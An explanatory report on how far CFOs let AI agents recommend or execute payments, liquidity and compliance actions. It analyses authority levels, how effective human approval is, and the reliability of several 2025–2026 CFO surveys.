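# Human final authority over AI recommendations in corporate finance: what CFOs allow and how well human approval works

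## What does it mean for a person to keep the final say over an AI's financial recommendation?

Companies use artificial intelligence (AI) to recommend when to move cash between accounts, when to pay suppliers and how to meet reporting duties. Finance leaders generally say that a person keeps final authority, which is the power to approve, change or refuse an action before it takes effect. This covers both someone who works out a payment with the help of software before sending it and someone who clicks "approve" on 200 requests in an afternoon, but the first person is much better placed to notice when the software is wrong.

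### Cash, payments and compliance

A chief financial officer (CFO) heads a company's finance department. According to the US Bureau of Labor Statistics' April 2025 guide *Financial Managers*, CFOs are responsible for the accuracy of an organisation's financial reporting. Other finance managers have narrower jobs. Controllers direct the preparation of financial reports, including those that government agencies require. Treasurers oversee investments and plans to raise capital. Cash managers track the money coming in and going out, and project whether the company will run short.

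Treasury is the part of the department that manages cash, bank accounts, borrowing and currency risk. Many companies have no separate treasury, and the controller or the CFO does the work. Its most basic concern is liquidity, the cash a company can use at once to meet what it owes. The Association of Corporate Treasurers' *Treasury and Cash Management Essentials*, a guide for accountants, puts liquidity ahead of everything else in treasury because a company that loses access to cash cannot keep operating. (A company with little cash in the bank can still be liquid, provided it can borrow.)

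A typical liquidity action is a sweep, in which the treasury moves a subsidiary's bank balance into a central account at the end of the day so that surpluses in one place offset borrowing in another. Paying a supplier's invoice is a payment action, and filing a sales-tax return by its deadline is a compliance action. The company can usually reverse a mistaken sweep the next morning because it owns both accounts. A mistaken supplier payment, however, transfers the money to someone else, and an incorrect tax return stays on file with the tax authority until the company corrects it.

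### Four levels of authority

Much of the newer finance software consists of AI agents, which are programs built on an AI model that carry out several steps towards a goal and can act in other systems, such as an accounting program or a bank's payment platform. Han (2026), in *Governing Agentic AI in FinTech*, sorts the authority a firm can give an agent into four levels: assist, recommend, act with approval and act autonomously. Han's examples come from banks and financial technology firms. The table gives three of them and adds a supplier invoice to show how the levels apply in an ordinary company's finance department.

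| Task | Assist | Recommend | Act with approval | Act autonomously |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Money-laundering alerts (Han) | Retrieve evidence | Recommend what to do with the alert | Close or escalate the alert | Monitor and act |
| Credit (Han) | Retrieve credit data | Recommend terms | Issue approved terms | Approve, deny or price |
| Trading (Han) | Retrieve market data | Propose trades | Submit approved orders | Execute and adapt |
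| Supplier invoice (added) | Show the payment terms and the cash forecast | Propose a payment date | Prepare the payment and send it after a person approves | Choose the date and pay |

The same model can sit in every column, but Han argues that how much the firm must later be able to show changes from one column to the next. If an agent only summarises a loan applicant's file, a human reviewer makes the lending decision and can explain it, but if the same agent is allowed to deny the loan, the firm has to reconstruct and explain the agent's decision when an examiner asks months later. "Verifiability gap" is Han's term for any shortfall between the evidence the firm needs to do this and the evidence it has kept.

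Keeping that evidence is difficult because outside providers update the models that agents run on. In one of Han's experiments on credit data, a routine model refresh moved an applicant's score by 0.0092, enough to cross the lender's threshold, so the refreshed model could not reproduce the original denial. Han tested constructed cases and credit applications, not corporate treasuries, and the claim that duties grow with authority is more an argument about governance than a measurement. But the argument extends fairly easily to payments. An auditor can ask a treasurer why the company paid a supplier 20 days early. If software made that choice, the company needs to have kept the forecast, the rules and the model version that produced it.

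### One invoice at each level

Suppose a supplier sends an invoice for $240,000, due in 30 days, with a 2% discount if the company pays within 10. Paying on day 10 saves $4,800, but the company gives up $235,200 twenty days sooner, which costs about $644 at an interest rate of 5%. That leaves it roughly $4,156 ahead, and the discount is worth taking unless the company is borrowing at more than 37% a year. This arithmetic is easy, but it is harder to tell whether the company will need that cash for payroll on day 15, whether the goods arrived, and whether the bank account on the invoice belongs to the supplier.

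At the assist level, the software reads the invoice, finds the discount terms and displays them beside the cash forecast. A finance manager decides when to pay, and staff enter and release the payment. They can change any of this until the bank executes the payment. If the software misreads "2%" as "3%", the error does no damage unless the manager relies on it.

When the software moves up to recommending, it proposes payment on day 10 and gives its reasons. The manager still decides and staff still act, so refusing loses only the discount. But the manager now sees an answer before working one out. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) notes in its review of earlier research that people agree more readily with an AI system when they see its decision before forming their own.

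Under "act with approval", the software fills in the payment of $235,200, dates it for day 10 and puts it in a queue. The manager can approve, change or reject it, and the software sends the instruction to the bank once it is approved. Until then, the manager can undo everything. After the payment is executed, the company has to recover the money from the bank or the supplier, and how easily it can do so depends on the payment method and the recipient's cooperation. The manager has the same right to refuse as at the "recommend" level, but nobody has to type in the supplier's name, the amount and the account number any more, which removes at least one chance to notice that something looks odd.

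When the software acts autonomously, it chooses the date and pays the invoice. People set the rule in advance (for example, take any discount that beats the cost of borrowing, for known suppliers, up to $250,000), but no person decides on this invoice. Managers can protect later payments by changing the rule or switching the software off, but they would again have to ask the supplier to return the $235,200 already sent.

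A person overseeing an AI system is commonly described as "in the loop" if an action waits for their approval, or "on the loop" if the system acts while they watch and can intervene. If the person doesn't respond, a system with a human on the loop pays anyway. A system with a human in the loop doesn't pay, and the company forgoes the $4,156 if the person still hasn't responded after day 10.

Whether a person on the loop has the final say therefore depends on timing. If the software schedules a payment on day 3 for execution on day 10, the person has a week to cancel it. If the software decides and pays within the same minute, the person can respond only after the money has been sent. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) analysed a similar arrangement called "contingent delegation", in which a subordinate acts without prior approval and a superior can reverse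 the action afterwards at a cost. In the model, the superior steps in only when the stakes exceed that cost, and lets smaller mistakes stand.

Vendors and researchers often use "human in the loop" more loosely. Mitchell and colleagues' definition covers people who give feedback, validate output, make decisions or label data. A company could meet that definition by having staff correct a sample of last month's payments, even if nobody had approved any of them beforehand.

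### The controls that companies already had

Approval steps are much older than AI. The Association of Corporate Treasurers lists prior authorisation of transactions by people with delegated authority first among the usual treasury controls. In practice, companies set spending limits. A payables clerk might release invoices up to $10,000, a treasury manager up to $100,000, and only the CFO anything larger (the amounts vary from company to company). Each limit is an approval threshold, an amount above which the action must go to someone else. Companies can set the same kind of threshold for an agent, so that it pays a $400 courier bill by itself but has to wait for a person on the $240,000 invoice. A company's AI therefore usually has a separate level of authority for each type and size of action.

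Maker-checker control, also called the four-eyes rule, requires one person to prepare a transaction and another to approve it. Kayhan (2024), a fraud-risk manager at Citigroup, justifies it on the ground that everyone eventually makes a mistake, however clever or well trained. Banks build the rule into their payment platforms. Citi's *Why Dual Approval Matters* recommends it for all online payments on its platform, where customers can require up to nine levels of approval for large or sensitive transactions. According to the same article, many businesses are still unfamiliar with the concept. Some companies will therefore add AI to their payments without a working approval routine in place.

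Under the wider principle of segregation of duties, a company divides the steps of a transaction so that no one person or system controls all of them. GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, says that no one individual should control all the critical stages of a process. *Separation of Duties*, a passage in the US government's purchase-card rules, applies the principle to buying, to keep both innocent errors and deliberate fraud from going unnoticed. In a treasury, the people who make and record a deal must not be the ones who confirm and settle it.

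These rules assume that the two parties see the transaction separately. Suppose, though, that an AI agent handles every step before approval. It reads the $240,000 invoice, matches it to a purchase order, updates the supplier's bank details, drafts the payment and writes a summary for the approver. A person still approves the payment, which formally satisfies the maker-checker rule, but that person is relying on the agent's description of its own work.

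### The right to refuse and the ability to refuse

Aghion and Tirole distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real (or effective) authority, which is actual control over the decision. Someone who approves payments has formal authority if they have the right to reject a payment, but they have effective authority only if they also have the time, information and skill to reject it when it matters.

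Their model has a superior and a subordinate choosing a project. The superior learns enough to judge for herself with probability E, and the subordinate with probability e. If she knows enough, she picks the best project, worth B. If she does not, she accepts whatever the subordinate proposes, which on average brings her a fraction α of B, because his aims only partly match hers. Before counting the cost of her effort, she can expect

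EB + (1 − E)eαB.

If a superior properly examines a share E of recommendations, and the subordinate has an answer in a share e of cases, the subordinate really decides in (1 − E)e of cases. When the superior is a treasurer who properly examines one recommendation in ten, and the subordinate is software that has an answer 95% of the time, the software decides about 86% of payments, even though the treasurer has formal authority over all of them.

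A superior who lacks information does best to rubber-stamp a recommendation, since her own guess would probably be worse. Informing herself gains her (1 − αe)B, where αe is the share of the benefit B she would get by approving blindly, so the gain shrinks as the subordinate improves. If B is the $4,156 on the invoice and following the software blindly captures 90% of it, a proper check is worth about $416. At 99%, it is worth about $42, or roughly half an hour of a US financial manager's time at the median wage of $77.74 an hour (Bureau of Labor Statistics, May 2024). Better software gives even a diligent approver less reason to check, so she can lose effective authority while the approval rule stays the same.

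In Aghion and Tirole's analysis, a superior with more subordinates gives less attention to each, and one who must answer quickly has no time to investigate. The Association of Corporate Treasurers points out that credit periods exist partly to give customers time to process deliveries and approve payments. Taking the discount on the invoice makes approval more urgent because it cuts that time from 30 days to 10.

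The model assumes that the subordinate's preferred project always does the superior at least some good, but a finance department also has to account for forged invoices, which do her none. Paying one would lose the company $235,200, as much as it gains from about 57 genuine early payments. An approver is valuable largely for catching these rare cases, and one who has reasonably stopped checking will miss them.

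In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) propose four conditions, each necessary, for a person's oversight of a system to reduce risk. One is causal power, which for someone approving invoices means that rejecting an invoice must actually stop the payment. Sterz and colleagues warn of "pseudo-options", such as a broken stop button, and a reject button that only logs an objection while the payment run continues would be another. Another condition is epistemic access, or knowing enough about the situation to act. The approver has to see, for example, that the supplier's bank details changed last week, and know why that is suspicious. A third is self-control, which includes being able to keep paying attention. Sterz and colleagues give the example of a job watching autonomous vehicles that is so dull that any normal person's mind wanders,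 and checking a long queue of nearly identical invoices is almost as dull.

The last condition is fitting intentions. A manager whose bonus depends on the discounts captured has a reason to approve the invoice with little scrutiny. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), which builds on the four conditions, says that designers may not be able to stop people with conflicting interests from overseeing badly, and suggests that more motivating work could make good intentions more likely. But the company sets the bonuses, and redesigning the approval screen won't change what they reward.

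Sterz and colleagues add that causal power, epistemic access and self-control are together enough to make a person morally responsible. On this account, a company can't make someone morally responsible just by naming them as the approver. If the approver means well but could not have known that the invoice was forged, they are not morally responsible for the loss, whoever is legally liable for it.

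## What have CFOs said they would let AI recommend or execute?

How much work reaches an approver depends on what the company delegates to AI. PYMNTS, a trade publisher that covers payments, asked CFOs several times in 2025 what they would let AI do. According to PYMNTS's *The C(AI)O Project*, its interviewers phone executives at US firms with at least $1 billion in annual revenue every month, alternating between CFOs and heads of product. Each 2025 survey covered 60 people.

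In a sample of 60, a single CFO who answers differently moves a result by 1.7 percentage points, so head counts are often more informative than percentages. PYMNTS's method notes give no response rate, which leaves open whether the CFOs who agree to a phone interview about AI are keener on it than the ones who decline. (PYMNTS names no sponsor for its July and October reports. It produced the May report with a partner, AI-ID, and it also offers its research team to other businesses.)

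### Plans and permissions in mid-2025

*The Agentic Trust Gap* (PYMNTS, 2025) is based on interviews with 60 CFOs between 6 and 16 May 2025. Fifty-one of them (85%) had no plans for agentic AI and nine were considering it. PYMNTS counted one of those nine (11%) as testing agents, but this is doubtful because it wrote in September that no firm had been using or piloting them in May. The report opens by contrasting the "only 11%" who were testing agents with the 97% of CFOs who understood that agents can act on their own, but the 11% is a share of the nine, not of all 60.

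The CFOs' reluctance to use agents had little to do with the quality of what AI wrote for them. In PYMNTS's *The Two Faces of AI* (2025), at least 91% of CFOs had high or complete trust in the output of generative AI (software that produces text and other content on request) in each of ten areas of work, including 98% for financial reporting. CFOs can trust this output and still have no plans for agents, as 85% did, because a person can correct a draft report before it leaves the office, while an agent that acts by itself removes that chance.

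By July more CFOs were interested. PYMNTS interviewed 60 CFOs between 15 and 25 July for *How Agentic AI Went From Zero to CFO Test Runs* (2025), and 39 of them (65%) had no plans to use AI agents, down from 51 in May. Four firms were using agents and three were piloting them. Chance alone would seldom produce a drop this large in samples of this size, and the drop's 95% interval (the range of true values that fit the answers reasonably well) runs from about 5 to 35 percentage points. The two groups may not match, though, because PYMNTS's method note for May describes firms with revenue of $250 million or more, whereas every firm in July had at least $1 billion. If bigger firms adopt agents earlier, part of the drop comes from the change in who answered.

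In July PYMNTS also asked CFOs how much access they would give an agent. "Access" meant both a direct view of internal directories, such as lists of employees, customers or suppliers, and permission to use them to take actions such as sending messages, starting payments or scheduling meetings. Twenty-eight CFOs (47%) would give no access, 27 (45%) limited access and five (8.3%) moderate access. None chose substantial or full access.

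PYMNTS explains in *AI Agents in the Enterprise* (2025), a companion to the July report, that an agent with moderate access can use the directories and carry out tasks with human approval, which is the "act with approval" level. Limited access must therefore allow less, probably only looking things up, and full access would be the autonomous level. On this reading, only five of the 60 CFOs would have let an agent act at all, even with human approval. Some of the others may have been willing to let an agent schedule meetings but not start payments, and they had to give one answer covering both.

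None of the 60 CFOs PYMNTS interviewed were ready to grant AI substantial or full autonomy, but the sample is too small to support its conclusion that no CFOs were. If 4.9% of all such CFOs were willing, a random sample of 60 would still have a 5% chance of including none of them, since (1 − 0.049)^60 ≈ 0.05. The result therefore makes it unlikely that more than about one in twenty were willing, but a smaller share could have been.

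Of the seven CFOs whose companies already used or piloted agents, three (43%) would grant moderate access, compared with only two of the other 53. The 95% interval for the 43% runs from 10% to 82%, so it is close to useless as an estimate of what adopters in general would allow. The difference between the two groups is firmer, since a split at least this lopsided would arise by chance just under 1% of the time (by Fisher's exact test, which suits small counts). It remains unclear whether using agents reassured these CFOs or whether they were already more relaxed when they adopted them.

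Forty-two CFOs (70%) also told PYMNTS they were very or extremely interested in using agents for financial planning and analysis, which includes budgets and forecasts. Only 19 (32%) said the same about treasury. This gap is too wide to be due to chance, regardless of how many CFOs were interested in both. Interest in risk management (45%) and governance and compliance (47%) fell in between.

PYMNTS suggests that treasury put CFOs off because a large company may have thousands of bank accounts in dozens of countries, where one wrong transfer can be costly. The CFOs did not give this reason themselves. PYMNTS may well be right, but 38 CFOs (63%) were highly interested in agents for cost management and working capital optimisation. Working capital is largely the money tied up in stock and unpaid invoices, and a company manages it partly by choosing when to pay its suppliers. At least 19 CFOs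 must have been keen on this and not on treasury, although both affect the same cash. Perhaps they took "optimisation" to mean advice, and "treasury" to mean giving software direct access to bank accounts.

Chief product officers were stricter, at least on one version of the question. PYMNTS interviewed 60 of them between 7 and 22 August for *From Zero to Beta* (2025), and PYMNTS (2025) reported elsewhere that 98% (59 of 60) were unwilling to give agents "action-level access to core systems". A later PYMNTS article, *Companies Trust AI's Advice but Not Its Actions*, describes the same 98% as not at all ready to give *fully autonomous* agents access to core systems. This is a much weaker claim, because someone can refuse full autonomy and still let an agent act with approval. People who quote these surveys are usually quoting PYMNTS's paraphrases, which vary.

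### October 2025: advice on cash

For *CFOs Push AI Forward but Keep a Hand on the Wheel* (2025), PYMNTS asked 60 CFOs about more specific tasks between 23 and 31 October. All already used some advanced form of AI for at least one finance task. Thirty-one (52%) were open to autonomous AI suggesting adjustments to liquidity or payment timing.

The 52% belongs at the "recommend" level, at which a person still decides and staff still send the money. PYMNTS introduces the figure with a sentence about CFOs' willingness to let AI "act autonomously", but the AI only comes up with the suggestion autonomously. *CFOs Are Letting AI Into the Finance Function, Carefully* (2025), a PYMNTS data book on the same survey, describes the 52% as CFOs who would allow AI to "recommend" these adjustments, and says that CFOs are comfortable with such support as long as humans keep final authority.

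The question also combines transfers between the company's own accounts with supplier payments, which are harder to undo, so the 31 CFOs may have been thinking of either.

Of the 60 CFOs surveyed, 31 said they would accept these suggestions, a group PYMNTS calls "the majority". The 95% interval for that share runs from 39% to 64%, so the survey supports only "about half". If exactly half of all such CFOs would accept the suggestions, a random sample of 60 would include 31 or more who would accept them about 45% of the time.

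The table lists the October answers and the level of authority each seems to involve. The head counts and intervals are calculated from PYMNTS's percentages.

| What AI would do | Level | When | CFOs willing, of 60 | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suggest changes to liquidity or payment timing | Recommend | Now | 31 (52%) | 39–64% |
| Generate visual summaries and insights for executives | Assist | Now | 25 (42%) | 30–54% |
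| Reallocate budgets, coordinate work across systems, reconcile accounts between subsidiaries, or run the month-end close | Act, with or without approval | Now | 19 at most for each (under a third) | No higher than 44% |
| Monitor new regulations and adapt finance functions to them | Act, with or without approval | "In future years" | 37 (62%) | 49–73% |
| Produce compliance reports and filings | Unclear (drafting or submitting) | "In future years" | 35 (58%) | 46–70% |
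| Optimise the capital structure (the mix of debt and equity) | Unclear | "In future years" | 30 (50%) | 38–62% |
| Give strategic recommendations | Recommend | "In future years" | 29 (48%) | 36–61% |

In the answers about the present, support falls when the AI has to change something. At most 19 CFOs would automate budget reallocation, compared with the 31 who would take advice on cash. Chance would produce a gap of 12 about 4% of the time if the answers to the two questions were unrelated, and less often if CFOs who were keen on AI tended to say yes to both, as seems likely. The drop is therefore probably real, although the tasks differ in more than the level of authority. For example, closing the books at month-end means working across several systems, and PYMNTS attributes the reluctance partly to that complexity.

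Expected benefits don't explain the pattern. Twenty-six CFOs (43%) expected a high impact on efficiency from agents that reallocate budgets, yet no more than 19 would automate the task. At least seven therefore expected a large gain from something they wouldn't hand over. With cash it was the other way round. In a later article on the October survey, PYMNTS reported that about one in three CFOs expected a high impact from agents that recommend when to hold cash, pay early or delay a payment. That is roughly 20 people, so around ten of the CFOs who would accept such advice didn't expect much from it. Advice costs little to accept when the CFO can ignore it. (PYMNTS presents this article as a list of ways in which CFOs are using agentic AI, but the percentages in it are mostly expectations of impact.)

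Many of the 31 had probably not seen good advice of this kind when they answered. Twenty-seven of the 60 CFOs (45%) were using AI to monitor working capital and cash flows, but only about 12 were using it for real-time forecasts and simulations. Software needs such a forecast to recommend a payment date. CFOs could come to think better or worse of the advice after comparing the forecasts with the bank balance for a few months.

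### What CFOs would allow later

The highest figures in the October survey are for what CFOs would let AI do in "future years." PYMNTS doesn't say how many years. Thirty-seven CFOs (62%) would let autonomous AI monitor new regulations and adapt financial functions to them, and 35 (58%) would let it produce compliance reports and filings. These CFOs could have assumed that the software would have become reliable by then and that auditors would accept it. The PYMNTS data book puts the 62% in its own headline without mentioning the future, close to the 52% for advice on cash, so a reader could easily take both figures as current.

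The survey behind these two headlines does not establish that CFOs trust AI more with compliance than with cash, even setting aside the difference in time. The same 60 people answered both questions, so the comparison depends on the CFOs who said yes to only one. Six more CFOs said yes only to regulation than said yes only to liquidity and payment timing, but the totals don't show how many were in each group.

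If the two answers were unrelated, about 18 CFOs would have accepted only the regulatory task and about 12 only the advice on cash. Chance would produce a split at least that uneven about 36% of the time. The same six-person difference would be stronger evidence if the answers were more closely related. At the extreme, six CFOs accepted only the regulatory task and none accepted only the advice on cash. The probability of a split that uneven is 3%, below the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance. But if even one CFO accepted only the advice on cash, the split would be seven to one and the probability would rise to 7%. The gap is therefore significant only if every CFO who accepted the advice on cash also accepted the regulatory task, which is fairly implausible.

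The questions also differ in what the AI would do. A CFO who accepts a suggestion about payment timing still makes the decision, while one who lets AI "adapt" finance functions to a new rule may be handing over that control. "Produce" is also ambiguous, because a company can have software prepare a tax return but require a person to sign it. Responsibility for mistakes is also different in compliance work. A survey could separate these cases by asking each CFO about the same four levels, and the same date, for both kinds of task.

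Most CFOs in the October survey were not open to full autonomy. PYMNTS reports that they were wary of letting AI evaluate mergers and acquisitions, negotiate with outside parties, run workflows that optimise themselves, or act as a "virtual CFO". It says the boundary lies between assistance and executive judgement, particularly for decisions that face outwards or can't be reversed. This explanation fits mergers and negotiations well enough, but it fits the rest of the survey less well. Compliance filings also go to an outside body, and 35 CFOs would eventually let AI produce them. CFOs were also reluctant to delegate self-optimising workflows, even though these are internal and the company could usually undo them.

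Another possible boundary is whether someone can check the AI's work against a written rule, as they could with a tax return but not a negotiation. But fewer than a third of CFOs would now automate reconciling accounts between subsidiaries, which is among the most rule-bound work in finance. It may not be possible to infer a single principle from the CFOs' answers, because some are about the present and others are about an undefined future.

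### The 2026 figures

PYMNTS surveyed 60 CFOs again in December 2025 for *What Happens When CFOs Get Serious About Gen AI* (2026), but it asked about their use of generative AI and its returns, not the authority they would give to agents. A May 2026 survey and the July survey for PYMNTS's *AI at Work* each covered 60 senior technology executives at companies with at least $1 billion in revenue, instead of CFOs.

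The May 2026 respondents worked for companies that make, build or sell goods. PYMNTS reported that every wholesale firm, 90% of retailers and 85% of construction firms limited agents to looking up information. Retailers were the only group in which anyone let an agent carry out tasks with human approval, and just 5% did. These percentages would fit groups of 20, in which case the 5% would be one executive. No firm fully allowed autonomous action. When asked about their main goal for the next five years, 85% of wholesale firms and 60% of retailers chose semi-autonomous AI with human oversight, and no one in either group chose full autonomy.

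In November 2026 PYMNTS published its Agentic Edge Index, which ranks large US companies by how extensively they use AI. According to its summary of the Index, *51% of Executives Say Internal Barriers Hold AI Back More Than Technology*, 89% of enterprises use agentic AI. But 78% would limit agents to reading company directories, and 20% would let them complete tasks with approval or act independently.

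| | July 2025 | Agentic Edge Index, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who answered | 60 CFOs | Executives at large US companies; the summary gives no number or job titles |
| Using agents | 7%, plus 5% piloting | 89% |
| Would give no access | 47% | About 2% (the remainder) |
| Would let agents read only | 45% ("limited" access) | 78% |
| Would let agents act with approval | 8.3% ("moderate" access) | 20%, together with the row below |
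| Would let agents act independently | 0% | Included in the 20% |

The Index almost certainly doesn't come from another survey of 60 people. In its top third of companies, 24% report annual revenue growth above 15%, and 46% use AI for invoice processing and reconciliation. A third of 60 is 20, and percentages of 20 companies are always multiples of five. The smallest group that can produce both figures after rounding is 37 companies (9 and 17 of them), which would put the whole sample above 100 unless PYMNTS weighted the answers or split the companies unevenly. PYMNTS may have pooled several surveys. It lists the Index alongside earlier reports on technology companies, financial services and goods firms. If it drew on the 2026 surveys in that series, many respondents were technology executives rather than CFOs.

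That matters for any comparison with July 2025. A head of technology who would let an agent complete tasks may be thinking of software tests or customer queries, and isn't responsible for the company's bank accounts. The categories may also have changed, since "reading company directories" is only a plausible match for "limited" access. Outright refusal fell from 47% to about 2%, a drop so large that some of it is probably real. The rise in permission to act, from 8.3% to 20%, is less certain. With 60 CFOs, the earlier figure has a confidence interval of 4% to 18%. Even if the Index covered 111 companies, the later figure's interval would be roughly 13% to 28%. The two intervals overlap, and a change of respondents could explain any remaining difference.

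In the Index, "using agentic AI" can mean something narrower than it did in 2025, when PYMNTS defined it as software that takes actions and makes decisions without human guidance, beyond predefined inputs. If 89% of companies use agents and 78% would limit them to reading directories, at least 67% use agents and would limit them this way. An agent that can only read is at the "assist" or "recommend" level, whatever the vendor calls it. PYMNTS's *How Large US Companies Put AI Agents to Work* (2026) makes the related point that these companies have adopted agents faster than they have allowed them to do the work.

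The 20% is harder to interpret because it combines companies that would require a person's approval with companies that would not. In July 2025 these were separate answers. Five CFOs would require approval, and none would let AI act without it. If nearly all of the 20% would require approval, executives in 2026 were about as unwilling to give up the final say as the CFOs were in 2025. But if a quarter of the 20% would let agents act independently, then 5% of large companies had already given up the final say for some tasks.

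## Do other surveys find the same reluctance?

Surveys by other organisations find very different levels of reluctance, largely because they ask about different things. In PYMNTS's *CFOs That Already Love Gen AI Are Most Ready for Agentic Applications*, none of the 60 CFOs would give agents both unrestricted access to company data and permission to execute transactions. But 88% of the finance leaders in OvationCXM's *When AI Agents Become Banking Customers* would let autonomous workflows run banking tasks "if appropriate controls are in place". The same CFO could give both answers, because OvationCXM's respondents could assume any controls they liked, including their own approval.

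OvationCXM sells software that coordinates work between banks and their customers, and the sponsors of the other surveys also sell to finance departments. Maximor, which sells accounting automation, had Wakefield Research poll CFOs for *CFOs Set New Bar for Finance AI* (2026). Kyriba, which sells treasury software, had the polling company Censuswide do the fieldwork for *Closing the Trust Gap* (2025). Workday, which sells finance and personnel software, made its *AI Agents Finance Report* on Australia and New Zealand with ADAPT, an Australian company that runs events for finance leaders. Deloitte, the accounting and consulting firm, polls North American CFOs for its CFO Signals series.

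The table lists the surveys roughly by date. Kyriba published its questions, which the table shortens. The wording for the other surveys comes from summaries by the sponsors, PYMNTS and the trade press.

| Who asked | Sponsor | When | Who answered | What the question was about | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Censuswide | Kyriba | Feb–Mar 2025 | 1,000 CFOs and other senior finance staff in the UK, France, Japan and US; revenue of $100m or more | Concern about the effect of security and privacy on the business's "financial health and outlook" | 76% concerned |
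| Censuswide | Kyriba | Feb–Mar 2025 | The same 1,000 | Which factors concern them about using AI in finance (any number of answers) | 41% security or leaks; 37% accuracy; 37% regulatory compliance |
| PYMNTS | None named | July 2025 | 60 US CFOs; $1bn or more | How much access to give agents, including permission to act | 8.3% moderate; 0% substantial or full |
| Wakefield Research | Maximor | Sept 2025 | 100 US CFOs; $50m–$500m | How critical human oversight is to accurate accounting data | 67% extremely or very; 30% somewhat |
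| Wakefield Research | Maximor | Sept 2025 | The same 100 | How far they trust AI to deliver accurate accounting data | 14% completely; 41% mostly; 33% somewhat; 12% slightly |
| Workday and ADAPT | Workday | By 2026 | CFOs in Australia and New Zealand | Whether they plan to retain a human in the loop | 87% |
| Centiment (a survey panel) | OvationCXM | April 2026 | 522 US finance leaders; under $5m to over $1bn | Whether they would let autonomous workflows run banking tasks "if appropriate controls are in place" | 88% |
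| Deloitte | Deloitte | Second quarter of 2026 | 200 North American CFOs; $1bn or more | Confidence in their organisation's current AI governance | 43% confident; 53.5% somewhat confident |

Only the PYMNTS and OvationCXM questions in the table are about what AI may do. The others measure worry, trust, oversight or confidence.

### What the promise of controls changes

OvationCXM's own figures are the best evidence of how much the wording matters, because they come from the same 522 people in the same month. The 88% is from its research page. In its press release, OvationCXM (2026) reported that 72% would let agentic AI carry out banking work if it was secure and compliant. Comfort with agentic AI was more than three-quarters among organisations already using AI tools, nearly 20 points above the whole sample. Overall comfort was therefore lower than either figure, probably in the high fifties.

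Neither page explains the gap between 88% and 72%, which amounts to about 84 people. "Autonomous workflows" may have sounded milder than "agentic AI", since a standing order is arguably an autonomous workflow. OvationCXM may also have counted a lukewarm answer, such as "probably", in one figure but not the other. In any case, the share comfortable with agents and the share that would allow autonomous workflows under good controls differ by about 30 points among the same respondents.

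The meaning of "allow" is also uncertain. OvationCXM defined agentic AI as systems that independently start and finish multi-step financial tasks within established rules, limits, approvals and governance controls. Because that definition includes approvals, one respondent could picture an agent paying a $400 courier bill without approval and another could picture the $240,000 invoice waiting for the CFO. Both would count towards the 88%, so the figure mixes "act with approval" with "act autonomously". Respondents wanted banks to offer transaction confirmation and a way to override the agent, so some of them probably had a human approver in mind. The remaining 12% may be more informative, because they did not agree even though they were free to imagine the controls.

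PYMNTS's question, by contrast, made CFOs more likely to express reluctance. It combined data access with permission to act, and it defined agentic AI as working without human guidance, which is nearly the opposite of OvationCXM's definition.

OvationCXM also asked nine months later than PYMNTS, and its respondents included controllers, treasurers and finance managers, some at companies far smaller than any in the PYMNTS survey. Attitudes could have softened in that time, and a small company with two bank accounts can watch an agent more easily than a multinational can. Job titles are less likely to explain the difference in results, because on a related question 83% of the CFOs OvationCXM surveyed were willing to pay their bank to connect agents, against 69% of its whole sample. To isolate the effect of promising controls, a pollster would have to mention them to only a random half of the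 sample.

### Trust, worry and oversight

Finance leaders can delegate work to software they don't fully trust. Of the 100 CFOs Maximor surveyed, 14 completely trusted AI to deliver accurate accounting data. But according to the Journal of Accountancy's *Agentic AI is handling more finance work*, 79 of them said that agentic tools handled at least a quarter of their accounting and finance workload. So at least 65 CFOs were giving that much work to tools they did not completely trust, though these figures don't show how much of it a person approved. By contrast, the CFOs PYMNTS interviewed in May 2025 trusted what generative AI wrote but mostly had no plans to use agents.

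The Maximor respondents had good reason not to trust AI completely. Eighty-six of them said their finance teams had come across inaccurate or invented data while using AI for finance tasks. The other 14 match the number who trusted AI completely, but the totals don't show whether they are the same people.

TreasurySpring's *AI in Treasury Report 2026* (2026), from a company that sells short-term investments to treasurers, reports that treasurers trust AI least with the job they would most like to hand over to it.

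When Kyriba asked finance leaders about using AI in finance, 41% named security or leaks of confidential information as a concern. Respondents could pick several factors, so the share with at least one concern was probably higher. Kyriba's survey is often quoted as evidence of distrust, and its best-known figure is a "trust gap" in which 76% of finance leaders worry about security and privacy. That figure comes from a question about how concerned they were about the impact of various factors on their business, not about AI in particular. Inflation (78%) and interest rates (75%) scored about the same.

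Klein (2025) covered the survey for CFO Brew and *Fortune* in *CFOs don’t trust AI, but nearly 90% say they use it anyway*, a headline that goes further than Kyriba's data. Kyriba's closest question to one about trust was how confident respondents were in the security and compliance of AI products on the market. It reported that 46% were confident and called the other 54% cautious. The sample also included "senior financial decision-makers" who were not CFOs, and 26% of respondents were under 35.

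Kyriba surveyed another 1,400 finance leaders in September 2025 and announced in *77% of Global CFOs Cite Security and Privacy Risks* (2026) that the trust gap "persists". The two surveys' results, 76% and 77%, are hard to compare because Kyriba raised the minimum revenue from $100 million to $500 million and doubled the number of countries to eight for the second. In Kyriba's *CFO Survey Global Report* on the second survey, 45% of respondents had integrated AI into all or the vast majority of their processes and another 47% into some, so their concerns had not kept many of them from using it.

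Workday's 87% figure concerns oversight. The report's web page says the CFOs "plan to retain" a human in the loop, while Workday's *How CFOs Can Govern the 'Black Box' of AI in Finance* says they are "insisting" on one. "Insisting" suggests more resistance than the original wording supports, because a CFO can plan to keep an approval step this year and drop it next year.

Workday also uses "human in the loop" loosely. The same article describes agents that reallocate working capital within preset limits without a human approver, and suggests that agents could safely detect anomalies in supplier payments on their own. It reserves human validation for matters such as responses to liquidity risk and material financial disclosures. A CFO who followed this advice could let agents make many routine decisions alone and still belong to the 87%.

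Workday's page gives no sample size. The data may come from ADAPT's CFO Edge event in Sydney, where ADAPT counted more than 150 senior finance leaders. FUJIFILM Business Innovation Australia's *Insights From ADAPT CFO Edge 2025* cites an ADAPT finding that 77% of CFOs thought their organisation was ineffective at getting measurable value from AI, and Workday reports that 77% of CFOs see no return on it. The matching figures suggest a common source but could be a coincidence. If the source is the same, the 87% may describe people who chose to attend one conference.

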